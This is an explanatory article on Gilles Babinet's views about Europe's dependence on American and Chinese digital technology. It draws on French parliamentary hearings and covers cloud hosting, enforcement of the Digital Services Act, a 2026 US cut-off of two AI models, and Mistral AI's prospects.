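# Gilles Babinet on European digital sovereignty and dependence on US and Chinese technology

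## Who Gilles Babinet is and the dependence he writes about

Gilles Babinet (born in Paris in 1967) is a French entrepreneur, author and columnist who has advised French governments on digital policy, on and off, since 2011. He argues that Europe relies too heavily on foreign digital technology, and that it could still build more of its own if it changed how it raises capital and regulates its market. His argument is part of a debate about digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state, or of the European Union, to make and enforce its own choices about the digital technology it uses. In this debate, dependence means reliance on a foreign supplier that the user cannot replace quickly or cheaply.

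The term "digital sovereignty" is about twenty years old. Bernard Benhamou, secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that he and a colleague had put it into print in 2006, in the review *Politique étrangère*, and that most experts then found the idea obscure (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2026). The idea is now familiar in French politics. The inquiry, chaired by the deputy Philippe Latombe, concluded in July 2026 with the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026). Latombe had questioned Babinet about digital sovereignty five years earlier.

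### Career, public roles and interests

Babinet left school at 15, passed the baccalauréat at 20 as an external candidate, and in 1989 started his first company, Escalade Industrie, which did building work at height. He then founded Absolut, a design and consulting firm, and in 2000 he started Musiwave in Paris to sell ringtones and music for mobile phones. Musiwave, his best-known company, was a big success. The American company Openwave bought it in 2006 for €139 million, according to the biography on Babinet's own site. Openwave sold it in 2007 to Microsoft, one of the firms that now dominate the European market.

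He went on to co-found eYeka, which lets brands put creative briefs to an online crowd, and Captain Dash, which made dashboards for marketing data and which he chaired until 2018. He was also a venture partner at Ventech, a venture capital firm, from 2006 to 2011, according to the Conseil national du numérique's *Déclarations d'intérêts des membres du CNNum*. He has therefore seen start-up fundraising as both a founder and an investor, which is relevant to what he says about European capital.

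Babinet's public career began with the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the French government's advisory council on digital matters. According to the BnF's *France. Conseil national du numérique*, the government created the council by decree in April 2011 and placed it alongside the minister for digital affairs. Babinet was its first president, for 14 months. He returned as vice-president in 2018 and became co-president in 2021 with the banker Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles.

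Between those two spells he became France's "Digital Champion", one of a group of national representatives who deal with the European Commission on digital questions. His own site gives 2013 as the start date, but his 2018 declaration of interests gives 2012, which fits better because the minister Fleur Pellerin appointed him after his first term at CNNum. The end date is less clear. London Speaker Bureau's *Gilles Babinet* gives 2018 as the end of the role, and a 2021 press kit from the Conseil national du numérique lists it among posts he has held. Yet the National Assembly used the title for him at a hearing in May 2021 and again in June 2025, so he or others evidently kept using it.

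At the hearing on 4 June 2025, the chair of the Assembly's foreign affairs committee introduced Babinet as co-president of CNNum. On 12 June, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, the minister Clara Chappaz announced a new body to replace CNNum, according to ActuIA's *Gilles Babinet*. Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard chair the new body, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Babinet is not a member, so the recommendations in the council's report on digital sovereignty, *Souveraineté numérique*, are not his. The report calls for public bodies, companies and open-source communities to work together.

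He now mostly teaches, speaks and campaigns. A-Speakers' *Gilles Babinet*, a speakers' bureau page written after he left CNNum, describes him as Digital Champion, a lecturer at the business school HEC, and leader of Café IA, a programme of public discussions about artificial intelligence that CNNum started. HEC Paris' *Gilles Babinet* lists his course subject as machine learning and the environment, and describes him as a member of the national committee on generative AI. He has also worked with the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, for more than a decade on studies of competitiveness and digital policy.

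Some of Babinet's business interests bear on his argument. While running Captain Dash, he was also a non-executive director of Linkbynet, a cloud services firm. In *Journey to Cloud*, a brochure on Microsoft's website, Linkbynet offers to help clients compare cloud providers, choose one and sign the contract. A firm like that earns money when companies move to the cloud, and most European companies use American cloud providers. The dates of the directorship are unclear, and his 2018 declaration does not mention it. According to Zonebourse's *Gilles Babinet*, he has sat on the supervisory board of IDI, a listed French investment company, since June 2019, so his calls for more European investment come from someone involved in the investment business. The speakers' bureau also sells a keynote by him on digital sovereignty. None of this shows that his income shapes his views, and the Linkbynet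 role, if anything, conflicts with his worry about American suppliers.

### Where he sets out his views

Most of Babinet's books are about subjects other than Europe's dependence on foreign technology. They include *L'Ère numérique* (2014), books on big data, corporate transformation and the reform of public services, a history of the internet (2023), and *Green IA* (2024), on artificial intelligence and the climate. He also writes columns for the business daily *Les Echos*, with which he publishes an annual ranking of how far France's 40 largest listed companies have gone digital. His 2015 columns cover subjects such as smart grids and a proposed levy on smartphones.

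The best evidence of Babinet's views on dependence is the transcripts of two parliamentary hearings, which record him at length and under questioning. He appeared with Mercadal-Delasalles at the first, on 6 May 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 72*, 2021). The second was a round table on technology and Western democracies on 4 June 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2025). He began there by admitting to the deputies that he had long believed the internet would strengthen democracy, and that events around the turn of the 2010s had changed his mind. When asked why France has no large social networks of its own, he moved quickly from politics to industry, discussing the lead of the dominant companies, the money available to challengers and the size of their home market.

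### The layers of digital technology

People in this debate usually picture digital technology as a stack, in which each layer runs on the one below. Chips are at the bottom. Data centres house them, cloud services rent them out, AI models run on them, and the applications people use are at the top. A company can be European at one layer and depend on American companies at all the others. For example, a French start-up that sells a transcription tool to doctors may write its own software, use an American model for the transcription, and run everything on Amazon's servers.

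At the level of chips the name that matters most is Nvidia, the American company whose processors do most of the work of training AI models. Buhler (2026), in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*, puts its share of the world market at 90%. (Pierre Buhler is a former French diplomat who teaches international relations at Sciences Po.)

About 45% of the world's data storage capacity is in data centres in the United States. Buhler's figure rises above 70% when it includes centres that American companies own in other countries, while European companies have less than 5%. Because American companies own much of the capacity outside the United States, a data centre in Frankfurt or Marseille does not by itself make Europe less dependent.

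Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power over the internet instead of buying machines. Companies that provide it on a very large scale are called hyperscalers. In Europe the main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and their customers include the French state. Benhamou complained to the Assemblée nationale that the government advocates sovereignty but buys American technology: it had repeatedly entrusted the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data, to Microsoft's cloud, and the education ministry had recently renewed its framework contracts with Microsoft.

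AI models are programs that developers train on huge quantities of text, images or other data. Training them takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to build and run AI. Caisse des Dépôts (2026), the French public investment institution, counts computing capacity as one of three inputs to AI, along with data and learning engines, and notes that most of the sector's spending goes on computing infrastructure and training. A country with good researchers can therefore still fall behind if it lacks computing capacity. Europe has model developers, most notably Mistral AI in Paris, but Buhler estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together meet 90% of consumer demand, and that with Google they hold 70% of the business market. The consumer figure leaves very little room for Google's own chatbot, so it is safer to treat it as a rough estimate.

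The dependence is most visible in applications. Google handles 90% of searches in Europe, according to Buhler. Meta and Google's YouTube lead in social networks, and almost every smartphone runs on software from Apple or Google. The dependence extends to payments, where companies under American control, such as Visa and Mastercard, process 61% of transactions in the euro area.

Europe depends less on Chinese technology, and in a different way. Three of the ten most valuable internet companies in the world are Chinese (the other seven are American), and TikTok has a large European audience, but Chinese firms supply little of the underlying infrastructure. They have, however, become serious competitors in AI models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, while customers generally reach the leading American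 models through servers that an American company controls. Buhler adds that the Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much.

### How large the dependence is

The most quoted figure comes from the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. As Benhamou cited it to the deputies, more than 80% of the digital technology that Europe uses comes from outside Europe. The figure includes Asian and all other foreign suppliers, so it does not measure American dominance. It also does not measure dependence in the strict sense, which is how hard a supplier is to replace. It counts webcams, which a country could buy from another supplier within a week, in the same way as cloud services, although moving a hospital's records or a ministry's software out of a cloud that staff have built their systems around can take years.

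Benhamou gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 72% of the European cloud market. *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, puts their share at two thirds, and Buhler puts it slightly higher. The differences are too small to affect anyone's argument. Buhler also says the three companies receive 83% of what Europeans spend on professional storage and software services. This looks high, since Germany's SAP is a major seller in that market, and the figure may be the share of all American suppliers.

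The debate over digital sovereignty is large but rests on surprisingly few official numbers. Thomas Courbe, who runs the enterprise directorate at the French economy ministry, concedes in *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains* (2026) that digital sovereignty is still a vague concept without agreed criteria. He points to a new public observatory that is to publish statistics on French dependence. Until it does, most of the figures in circulation come from people who are already arguing for a position.

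A large market share also does not by itself give power over the customer. To explain how it can, Buhler draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe two ways a state can exploit a network that runs through its territory or its companies. It can watch what passes through the network, and it can cut someone off from it.

The surveillance depends on extraterritorial law, which reaches data or companies abroad. The standard example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data when federal authorities lawfully demand it, wherever the data is stored. An American order can therefore reach the files a French hospital keeps in a Microsoft data centre near Paris. Moving the servers doesn't resolve the European worry, which is about who owns the company.

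Being cut off was for a long time the more theoretical danger. Then the United States imposed sanctions on several judges of the International Criminal Court over arrest warrants against Israeli leaders, and the judges' payment cards stopped working. Buhler recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. A European company that had built a product on them would have lost its main component without warning, with nobody in Europe to appeal to.

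Some in the French debate, including Benhamou, warn of "vassalisation", or vassalage, meaning dependence so deep that the supplier or its government can dictate terms. Losing access to two AI models falls well short of that, and customers could turn to other suppliers, for instance by downloading a Chinese model. No foreign government can switch off such a model once it is running on a machine in Lyon, though the buyer would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version. Buhler thinks the ban has already pushed some customers toward Chinese models.

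## What he means by digital sovereignty, from cloud hosting to enforcing the law

At the Assemblée nationale hearing of 6 May 2021, Latombe asked whether "sovereignty" was becoming a slogan, as "green" had, and how Babinet would define it. Babinet welcomed the question because people often associate the word with anti-globalist or anti-Atlanticist thinking. He said that sovereignty can only follow from a political project, and that it now depends on technology. Borders only partly constrain digital services, so a country has to work out what holds its people together when territory no longer determines this. He admitted that sovereignty was hard to define clearly.

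Babinet's idea of digital sovereignty is broader than the ability to make and enforce one's own choices about technology, because a country must first know what it wants. Taken literally, this means that a state that bought only French servers but had no idea what it wanted from them would not be sovereign.

He also described the American digital project as economic, the Israeli one as military and the Chinese one as expansionist, and said Europe is looking for something more inclusive. He didn't defend these one-line labels. The American one is doubtful even on his own evidence, since he went on to recommend DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a model for Europe. The European one is the vaguest, and he said himself that it needed spelling out.

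His additions were mostly about culture. He cited *The Code*, Margaret O'Mara's history of Silicon Valley, to argue that a region's books and university courses help to make it a technological power. He concluded that France should build its own digital culture instead of importing one. He was surprised at how often he still had to persuade journalists, researchers and politicians that using technology does not mean submitting to foreign models. Although he distanced himself from anti-Atlanticism, at the same hearing he called, in a personal capacity, for a European defence capability independent of NATO, with a large cyber component.

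Mercadal-Delasalles, sitting beside him, offered a more practical test, defining sovereignty as the limit below which an organisation does not hand its vital parts to others. She borrowed a rule from banking, to spread what you entrust among several suppliers, and added that a country must understand its systems well enough to build them itself later. An official could check a cloud contract against that test much more easily than against a political project.

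### The state beside the companies

Babinet had been more concrete a year earlier in *Être souverain en 2030*, an article with Théophile Lenoir, who then ran the digital programme at the Institut Montaigne (Babinet and Lenoir, 2020). It begins with the things for which states already rely on foreign systems, including the storage of essential data, mapping, traffic management and defence software. Babinet and Lenoir choose to rethink what sovereignty means rather than restore the old model, in which states had a monopoly on authority and made binding rules by democratic vote. They argue that the state should now stand beside technology companies rather than above them, because it mostly lacks the companies' understanding of their own systems.

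Babinet and Lenoir's first case is 5G mobile networks and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. They fear that one line of code among millions might copy all the network's traffic to a server in China, or that China might be able to shut the network down remotely. A government could require operators to buy only from trusted suppliers, but that would slow the rollout, and falling behind harms security as well as the economy. Babinet and Lenoir prefer the European Commission's approach, which is to manage the risk. Operators assess each supplier, taking into account its home country and that country's place in world politics. Operators also keep risky equipment away from sensitive sites such as ministries, and avoid depending heavily on any one company. Babinet and Lenoir compare this with how aircraft makers build safe planes out of foreign parts.

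The second case is disinformation. France had responded with a law that lets a judge order platforms to remove plainly false content. Babinet and Lenoir think this is too slow for the volume and speed of disinformation, and that it targets the wrong problem. They are less concerned that false claims exist online than that online mechanisms give them far more weight than they deserve. To see how this happens, the state needs information that only the platforms hold about who is posting and how they behave, so it should demand access to that information before it demands deletions. They apply the same reasoning to recruitment software that might discriminate. The company is best placed to run the tests, while the state should set the specification, check that the company has done the work and punish it if it hasn't.

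All of this depends on the state having enough expertise to check companies' claims without having to take their word for it. Babinet and Lenoir acknowledge this and warn against naivety. They want better-informed politicians, more technical skill in the civil service, and stress tests and outside audits like those in accounting and finance.

Another gap, which they don't discuss, is that an audit can find hidden code but can't protect a customer from an order that a foreign government later gives the supplier. In their scheme, only the advice not to depend too heavily on one company helps with that.

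### The Health Data Hub

The test case for cloud hosting in France was the Health Data Hub, a platform for medical researchers that runs on Microsoft's cloud. In October 2020 the data protection authority, the CNIL, argued that the host should be a company subject only to European law. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the platform, but it accepted that American authorities might demand data from Microsoft and asked for further safeguards.

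Babinet told the Assemblée nationale in 2021 that he disagreed with the positions commonly taken by bodies such as these two. He said he was speaking for himself, since CNNum had not taken a position. He treated hosting as a short-term question of weighing a tool's risks against its benefits, and thought everyone should be able to use the hyperscalers' tools. He acknowledged that someone could use the data for intelligence, and said France had to deal with this. He considered industrial policy, cybersecurity, microprocessors and education to be separate, long-term questions.

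There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers can use the platform now and waiting for a French host to catch up would delay their work. But Babinet gave no figures for the benefit or the risk, and the risk is harder to undo. A hospital can make up for a slow year of research, but nobody can take medical records back from an intelligence agency that has copied them. Separating the short term from the long term is also harder than he made it sound, since each year on one company's cloud makes leaving more expensive.

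His position is also hard to reconcile with the previous year's article. Under the 5G method, an official would ask where the supplier comes from, how sensitive the site is and whether everything depends on one company. A national store of health records on a single American cloud does badly on all three. Babinet could have answered that the United States, unlike China, is an ally, which was a stronger answer in 2021 than it is now. The dispute was still going on in April 2026, when Benhamou complained to the Assemblée nationale.

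### The exchange with Sophia Chikirou

Hosting came up again at the round table of 4 June 2025. Sophia Chikirou, a deputy for the left-wing party La France insoumise, told the speakers that they were missing the central problem of who owns the means of producing, distributing and storing data. She asked why France keeps its most sensitive data, including that of its health system, on American-owned servers to which the United States applies its own law even abroad, and why French companies had no French storage service to use.

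Babinet answered by pointing to EUCS, the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services, which was still under discussion. He described it as a way to guarantee the integrity of data stored in Europe. But he told the Assemblée nationale that he personally thought it would change nothing about how platforms work, because where data is stored has no effect on their algorithms. He therefore did not see the problem. Chikirou replied that it was important and that she would explain it to him, but the discussion moved on before she did.

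He was right on the narrow point that a social network ranks posts the same way whether its videos are stored in Dublin or in Virginia. French ownership of the servers would not by itself make anyone's feed calmer. The round table was about disinformation, which explains his focus on algorithms. Another speaker, Vincent Champain of the think tank Observatoire du long terme, partly supported him, observing that Americans have most of the same problems even though the companies and the data are in their own country.

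Chikirou had asked about ownership and whose law applies, but Babinet answered about location instead. EUCS was a strange example to choose, because governments had spent years arguing over how that scheme should handle her question. France wanted the highest level of certification to require that a provider be out of reach of non-European law, but a March 2024 draft dropped the requirement.

A Dutch case shows the difference between location and ownership more clearly. The Netherlands vetoed an American group's purchase of Solvinity, a Dutch IT company, according to Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en nous focalisant sur notre souveraineté* (2026). The Dutch government objected to the change of owner, since a takeover doesn't move any servers.

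The economist Cristina Caffarra has made a different argument against treating the cloud as mere storage, though not in reply to Babinet. She spoke for Eurostack, an association of European technology companies, at a hearing on 26 March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2026). She argued that the cloud is a launch pad, though Europe long thought of it as passive infrastructure, like water or electricity (which, she added, Europe would not let foreigners run either). A company that rents storage from a hyperscaler, she said, goes on to use its databases, data management and business applications, and ends up dependent at every level.

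Yann Lechelle, a former head of the French cloud company Scaleway who appeared with Caffarra, made a useful distinction between what a customer buys and what it rents. Chips belong to whoever has bought them, even if they come from abroad, but nearly everything above the chips is a rented service that the provider can end. Both have an interest in saying so, since Eurostack's members sell the alternatives. Still, Caffarra describes fairly well how the large cloud companies sell, and her account undermines Babinet's separation of storage from everything that runs on top of it.

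### Laws that Brussels hesitates to apply

Babinet's own worry, he told the Assemblée nationale in 2025, was that Europe was not fully applying the laws it already had for online platforms. The main one is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. He thought the reasons were political. The Commission had "le marteau qui tremble" (a trembling hammer), he said, because the United States was being confrontational and its vice-president, J. D. Vance, kept accusing Europe of wanting to censor.

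Babinet's idea of sovereignty is most definite when it concerns enforcing the law. Europe has democratically written its choice into law, but a foreign government's displeasure stops it from enforcing that law. Even if Europe owned all its data centres, it could still back down from imposing a fine.

He thought the fines were too small. When a regulator fines one of the American giants, he said, its share price rises the same day because investors are relieved at how little it has to pay. He gave no examples, and this surely doesn't happen every time, but it is plausible when investors had expected a larger fine. He wanted judges to raise the penalty when a company appeals and loses, so that it would no longer be worth paying lawyers to delay. He also wanted companies to answer in court for "dark patterns", which are screens designed to steer users against their own interests, such as cookie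 banners that make accepting much easier than refusing.

In 2020, Babinet wanted the state to work side by side with the platforms and ask them for transparency. By 2025 his tone had changed. He was urging deputies to read *Careless People*, the memoir of the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams, and telling them that the platforms do not wish us well. One of his examples suggests why transparency had disappointed him, since it shows how a company can meet a demand for openness and still remain opaque. When people ask Twitter (now X) why it shows them what it does, he said, it refers them to a recommendation algorithm that it published four years ago (in fact, in March 2023). That code is out of date, and the company has since added layers that nobody outside can see.

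His remedy was to let users replace the algorithm that ranks what they see with one of their choice, as some smaller networks such as Bluesky already allow. He wanted a new part of the DSA to require this of the large platforms. He did not call for stricter control over content, warning that overly tight rules could lead to censorship.

Events since then have partly borne him out. The pressure was real, and the Commission acted in spite of it, though slowly. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

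Caffarra thinks that much of the fear in Brussels comes from lobbying. At the Assemblée nationale she described well-organised lobbyists who tell officials that any move away from American suppliers would be extremely risky, and European exporters who repeat the message because they sell a lot in the United States. This complicates Babinet's account, in which the threat comes from Washington. If she is right, a friendlier American government would not be enough to make the Commission act firmly.

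### Vassalage and the cut-off of June 2026

Strong language about Europe's position was common in France well before 2026. Nocetti (2021) used "digital colony" in the title *L’Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?*, though in quotation marks and as a question. At the 2025 round table, Guillaume Bigot, a deputy for the Rassemblement national, asked the speakers to explain French resignation to "American digital colonisation". Babinet did not take up the phrase in his reply. He used neither "colonie" nor "vassalisation" at that hearing, at the 2021 hearing or in his article with Lenoir.

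What he said about the DSA nevertheless comes close to describing vassalage, because his Commission holds back from enforcing its own law when Washington objects. It falls short of that because the fine on X shows that Europe still had a choice. His position on the cloud, if anything, softened between 2021 and 2025, from a risk that France had to deal with to a problem he could not see, although the two hearings were about different subjects.

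Both hearings came before the clearest test so far, the American order of 12 June 2026 that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNNum's successor, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, responded within weeks in *Dependance Day ?* (2026). The council said the episode made real the "kill switch", the power to turn off a service remotely. It also noted that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that Nicolas Guillou, one of the sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services.

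It is not entirely clear who lost access. The council says non-Americans did, while Buhler refers to foreign nationals. By both accounts, access depended on nationality, not location, and the council counts the many foreign developers at American technology companies among those affected. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the Commerce Department using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, which came back on 1 July. That leaves open whether American customers lost them too. If they did, the episode looks less like pressure on Europe and more like a government taking control of a technology it considers dangerous, with Europeans among those who had no say.

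Either way, it lasted less than three weeks and involved two models. Nobody asked Europe for anything in return for restoring them, so it is weak evidence of vassalage, if that means having terms dictated to you. The council itself thinks a large and lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, is unlikely. The episode does show that an American administration has the power to cut off access and will use it without notice.

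The council says that hosting data and computing power on French soil might give France something to bargain with, but would not be enough to prevent a cut-off. This is awkward for Babinet's position on the cloud, because it shares his premise that location changes little but leads to Chikirou's conclusion that ownership is what matters.

Babinet's method of weighing risks has held up better than his conclusion about the Health Data Hub. When he assessed the platform in 2021, he named spying as the danger and did not mention that the service might stop. A company that uses an American model to draft its marketing can accept that risk and switch supplier if it has to, but a national health platform that would need years to move probably can't. The council now advises every company and public body to carry out a risk analysis and keep it up to date, which is much the same exercise Babinet asked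 for, with interruption added to the risks.

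## Where he thinks Europe can still produce champions, and the case of Mistral AI

At the round table of 4 June 2025, Bigot asked why France had not built its own platforms, and gave the video site Dailymotion as an example of one it could have backed. Babinet's answer to the Assemblée nationale was about timing.

Babinet said the internet develops in phases. Online shopping came first, then smartphones and mobile services, then social networks, then AI. Each phase begins when a technology is mature and people find new uses for it. The leading companies then refine their algorithms until newcomers have no realistic hope of competing with them directly. He thought search engines and social networks had reached that point. He said Qwant, a French search engine meant to compete with Google, showed how hard it is to make up a twenty-year delay.

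He also thought a new cycle was about to begin. He expected AI to produce a new type of social network, of which TikTok might be an early example, and said this could give French or European companies a chance to enter the market. He wasn't sure the new networks would be a good thing. He added that to succeed, Europe still needed access to capital and a market as unified as the American one.

The opening Babinet described is for new consumer services that use AI, which is narrower than Europe catching up in AI generally. In that answer he mentioned OpenAI only to show how much money such projects now take, and he didn't say whether a European company could build models as good as OpenAI's.

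### Qwant, Google and TikTok

Qwant is a weaker example because it never really tested whether a European company could build a rival search engine. It launched in 2013, fifteen years after Google, and for most of its life it bought a large part of its results from Microsoft's Bing and mainly added privacy. It is only now trying to build a rival, with the Berlin company Ecosia.

Bing is better evidence. Microsoft had plenty of money, good engineers and the whole American market, yet Bing still handles only a few percent of the world's searches. That supports Babinet's conclusion that search is lost, but it casts doubt on his reason, because Microsoft could surely have matched Google's algorithms if algorithms were all that mattered. In August 2024 an American federal judge found that Google had unlawfully protected its monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default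 search engine. Those payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. (The judge also found that the extra searches gave Google data with which to improve its results, so quality and distribution are hard to separate.)

The two explanations call for different policies, because a competition authority can ban a contract but no law can remove a twenty-year technical lead. OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a summary of a Sciences Po seminar held on 2 February 2024, records Babinet calling for a European Commission with enough political vision to defend competition law, and saying that Europe would have to accept a clash with the Americans.

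TikTok is harder for the argument to explain. It absorbed the app Musical.ly and its Western users in 2018, when Facebook was fourteen years old and already owned Instagram, and it still won an enormous audience. Babinet can reply that TikTok belongs to the next phase, because an algorithm picks the videos and it hardly matters who a user's friends are. But if every successful newcomer counts as the start of a new phase, the rule that nobody can break into an old one can never be proved wrong.

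Champain, who answered just before Babinet, was less fatalistic. He attributed the success of platforms to quality, luck and being first, and thought a consortium of European media companies should try to build one, even against a leader with 500 million users. He ruled out a state platform because he thought people would not want to chat in a space run by the government. He admitted that existing alternatives such as Bluesky struggle to attract the public, which is roughly what one would expect from Babinet's argument.

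### Whether the AI phase is still open

By the end of September 2025, less than four months after the hearing, Meta and OpenAI had both entered the market Babinet had pointed to by launching feeds of AI-generated video. The market is still open, since TikTok was not the first of its kind either, but a European company would again be starting from behind.

In *Souveraineté dans l'IA*, a column published in *Les Echos* three months before the hearing, Amsterdam law professor Schrepel (2025) argues that the layer below is closing. That layer consists of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. He argues that these models benefit from increasing returns. Each new user makes the next one easier to attract, because developers build compatible applications, the company gets exclusive data, and other firms want to work with it. Schrepel concludes that Europe,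 with 450 million people, is too small to succeed alone. He thinks even the United States is too small, and that China's 1.4 billion people will eventually give it the better models. He proposes a transatlantic alliance, to which Europe would bring its market and France's nuclear electricity, and the United States its more fluid capital markets.

The mechanism is plausible but probably weaker for models than for social networks. A developer can often switch a product to another company's model by changing some code and testing again, which is much easier than persuading all your friends to leave Instagram. Latecomers have also entered the market. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French research institute IFRI, describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough as a major optimisation of existing techniques. Pajot doubts some of the company's figures but thinks its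 success calls into question a race based only on computing power.

Schrepel's argument from population is the least convincing part. If population decided the matter, Europe would be ahead of the United States, and India would be level with China. Companies sell abroad, so a large home market is only a starting advantage.

The alliance looks less safe than it did in March 2025, because Europe still depends on the US for models that Washington can withdraw without notice, as it did in June 2026. Schrepel has a stronger point when he complains that Europeans who talk of independence treat Washington and Beijing as equal risks.

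### Chips, steel and specialisation

Sixteen months before the round table, at the Sciences Po seminar, Babinet had given a different answer about where Europe should compete. He defended the specialisation of nations as very efficient and complained that talk of sovereignty often came with contempt for the market. He called it unrealistic to tell Europeans that they would manufacture chips again, because only one European industrial plan, Airbus, had succeeded in seventy years.

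He proposed instead that Europe specialise in combining AI with environmental services. In steel, for example, he expected a significant part of the value to come from recycling by 2030, so a steelmaker would need to track the metal through its whole life, across the records of many companies. Those records are rarely compatible, and OFCE reports him saying that AI is unusually good at joining them.

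He overstated the point about chips. STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP all make them in Europe, although not the advanced processors that AI needs. He has been right so far about those processors, and in 2025 Intel dropped its plan for a heavily subsidised factory in Magdeburg. The best example supporting his view is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced processors. Europe has a strong position in lithography without making the processors itself.

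Babinet's earlier answer, heavy industry, is more likely to produce European champions than his later one, social networks. European companies in heavy industry already have the data and the customers. Social networks give the leader the greatest advantage, and Europe has no large company there to build on.

### Open source and the Chinese models

Late in the 2025 round table, the deputy Constance Le Grip asked how the governance of the internet might change. Babinet thought bodies such as ICANN, which manages domain names, would be hard to reform. He told the Assemblée nationale that Europe could build on open source, which he described as an alternative form of governance because anyone can inspect and audit an open system. Users who dislike how an open-source program works can also copy the code and change it without asking its owner.

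Babinet was not talking about AI models, and the idea is somewhat weaker when applied to them. A programmer can read open-source code line by line, but an open-weight model is a file of billions of numbers, usually published without the training data. Nobody can tell from reading it how the model will behave. Users can test and adapt the model, but this is less than the audit Babinet had in mind.

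The strongest of these models are also Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, first in early December 2026. If a hospital in Lille downloads it and runs it on its own machines, Moonshot doesn't see the patients' data, so the hospital is protected against surveillance as well as a cut-off.

Other kinds of dependence remain. The hospital's machines probably contain Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls, and if it rents those machines from Amazon, American law applies again. The model's answers also reflect choices Moonshot made in training, and testing may not reveal all of them. If Moonshot stopped publishing new versions, the hospital could keep using the old one while it looked for a replacement. Customers of a hosted model may not get that time.

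### Mistral AI

Mistral AI is the obvious candidate for a European champion in AI, meaning a company large enough to compete with the American and Chinese leaders. Babinet did not mention it at the 2024 seminar or the 2025 round table. Its record is therefore a test of his argument, and the views of its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, should not be read as Babinet's.

Mensch founded the company with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. In sworn testimony on 12 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), he said Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion. By his account, it was targeting €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and spending about the same amount on research and development. He said three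 quarters of its revenue came from Europe, including 30% from France. Its customers included Stellantis, TotalEnergies and BNP Paribas. This business is closer to the industrial specialisation Babinet recommended in 2024 than to the social networks he talked about in 2025.

Mistral AI's valuation soon rose to more than €21 billion, when it raised €3 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics, according to the company's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) dates the news to 8 September. Excluding the new money, investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion, about 50% more than in May.

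Mistral is a big company by European standards but still much smaller than the leaders. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to its finance chief. Mistral's plans for compute show the same gap. Mensch wants one gigawatt of capacity by 2029, which he called still insufficient. The largest of the company's own sites that he described was an 80-megawatt centre planned for France in 2027. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion over five years, and the September round would pay for less than a tenth of that.

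Mistral also depends on American suppliers. In June 2025 it announced a computing service that would use 18,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia is also a shareholder. Asked how Europe could compete, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that it obviously could not without non-European suppliers. He also said that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the company, and that he would have been delighted to bring in European ones but had found none.

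Mistral's early partnership with Microsoft in 2024 had already caused a political row. Bourgeot notes in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit* that Mistral had campaigned for a looser AI Act as a champion of open source, then turned to proprietary models. Bourgeot still sees Mistral's technical success with limited resources as a sign that Europe can catch up if it fixes the economics that push promising start-ups towards the American giants.

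Mensch defines sovereignty as bargaining power. He argued that Europe has none if it imports all its digital services from the United States, and that it must make some of them, and perhaps export them, to gain any. He is also more hopeful than Babinet about markets with entrenched leaders, since he thinks AI can open the cloud market to new competitors. Basic services such as storage earn thin margins, so a newcomer that starts there can't pay for research. AI earns a gross margin of about 50%, by his estimate, so a company can start with AI and then expand into basic services. Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026) reports nearly the opposite view from two researchers at the AI Now Institute, who say that sovereignty in AI is impossible without sovereignty in the cloud. Mistral's need to build its own data centres suggests that they are at least partly right.

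He ended his testimony by warning that Europe must combine its AI skills with its electricity, or "nous allons devenir un État vassal" (we will become a vassal state). He said that within two years richer companies would have taken up France's spare electricity, and it would be too late to invest.

Mensch has a commercial interest in the warning, since he was asking for public contracts to favour European AI companies and Mistral already gets about 20% of its revenue from public buyers. His figures are also inconsistent. He first put Europe's future spending on AI at about €1 trillion a year, and later at €8 trillion, based on €10,000 each for 400 million people, which is actually €4 trillion. He may still be right to worry about electricity, but a two-year deadline needs more reliable figures to support it.

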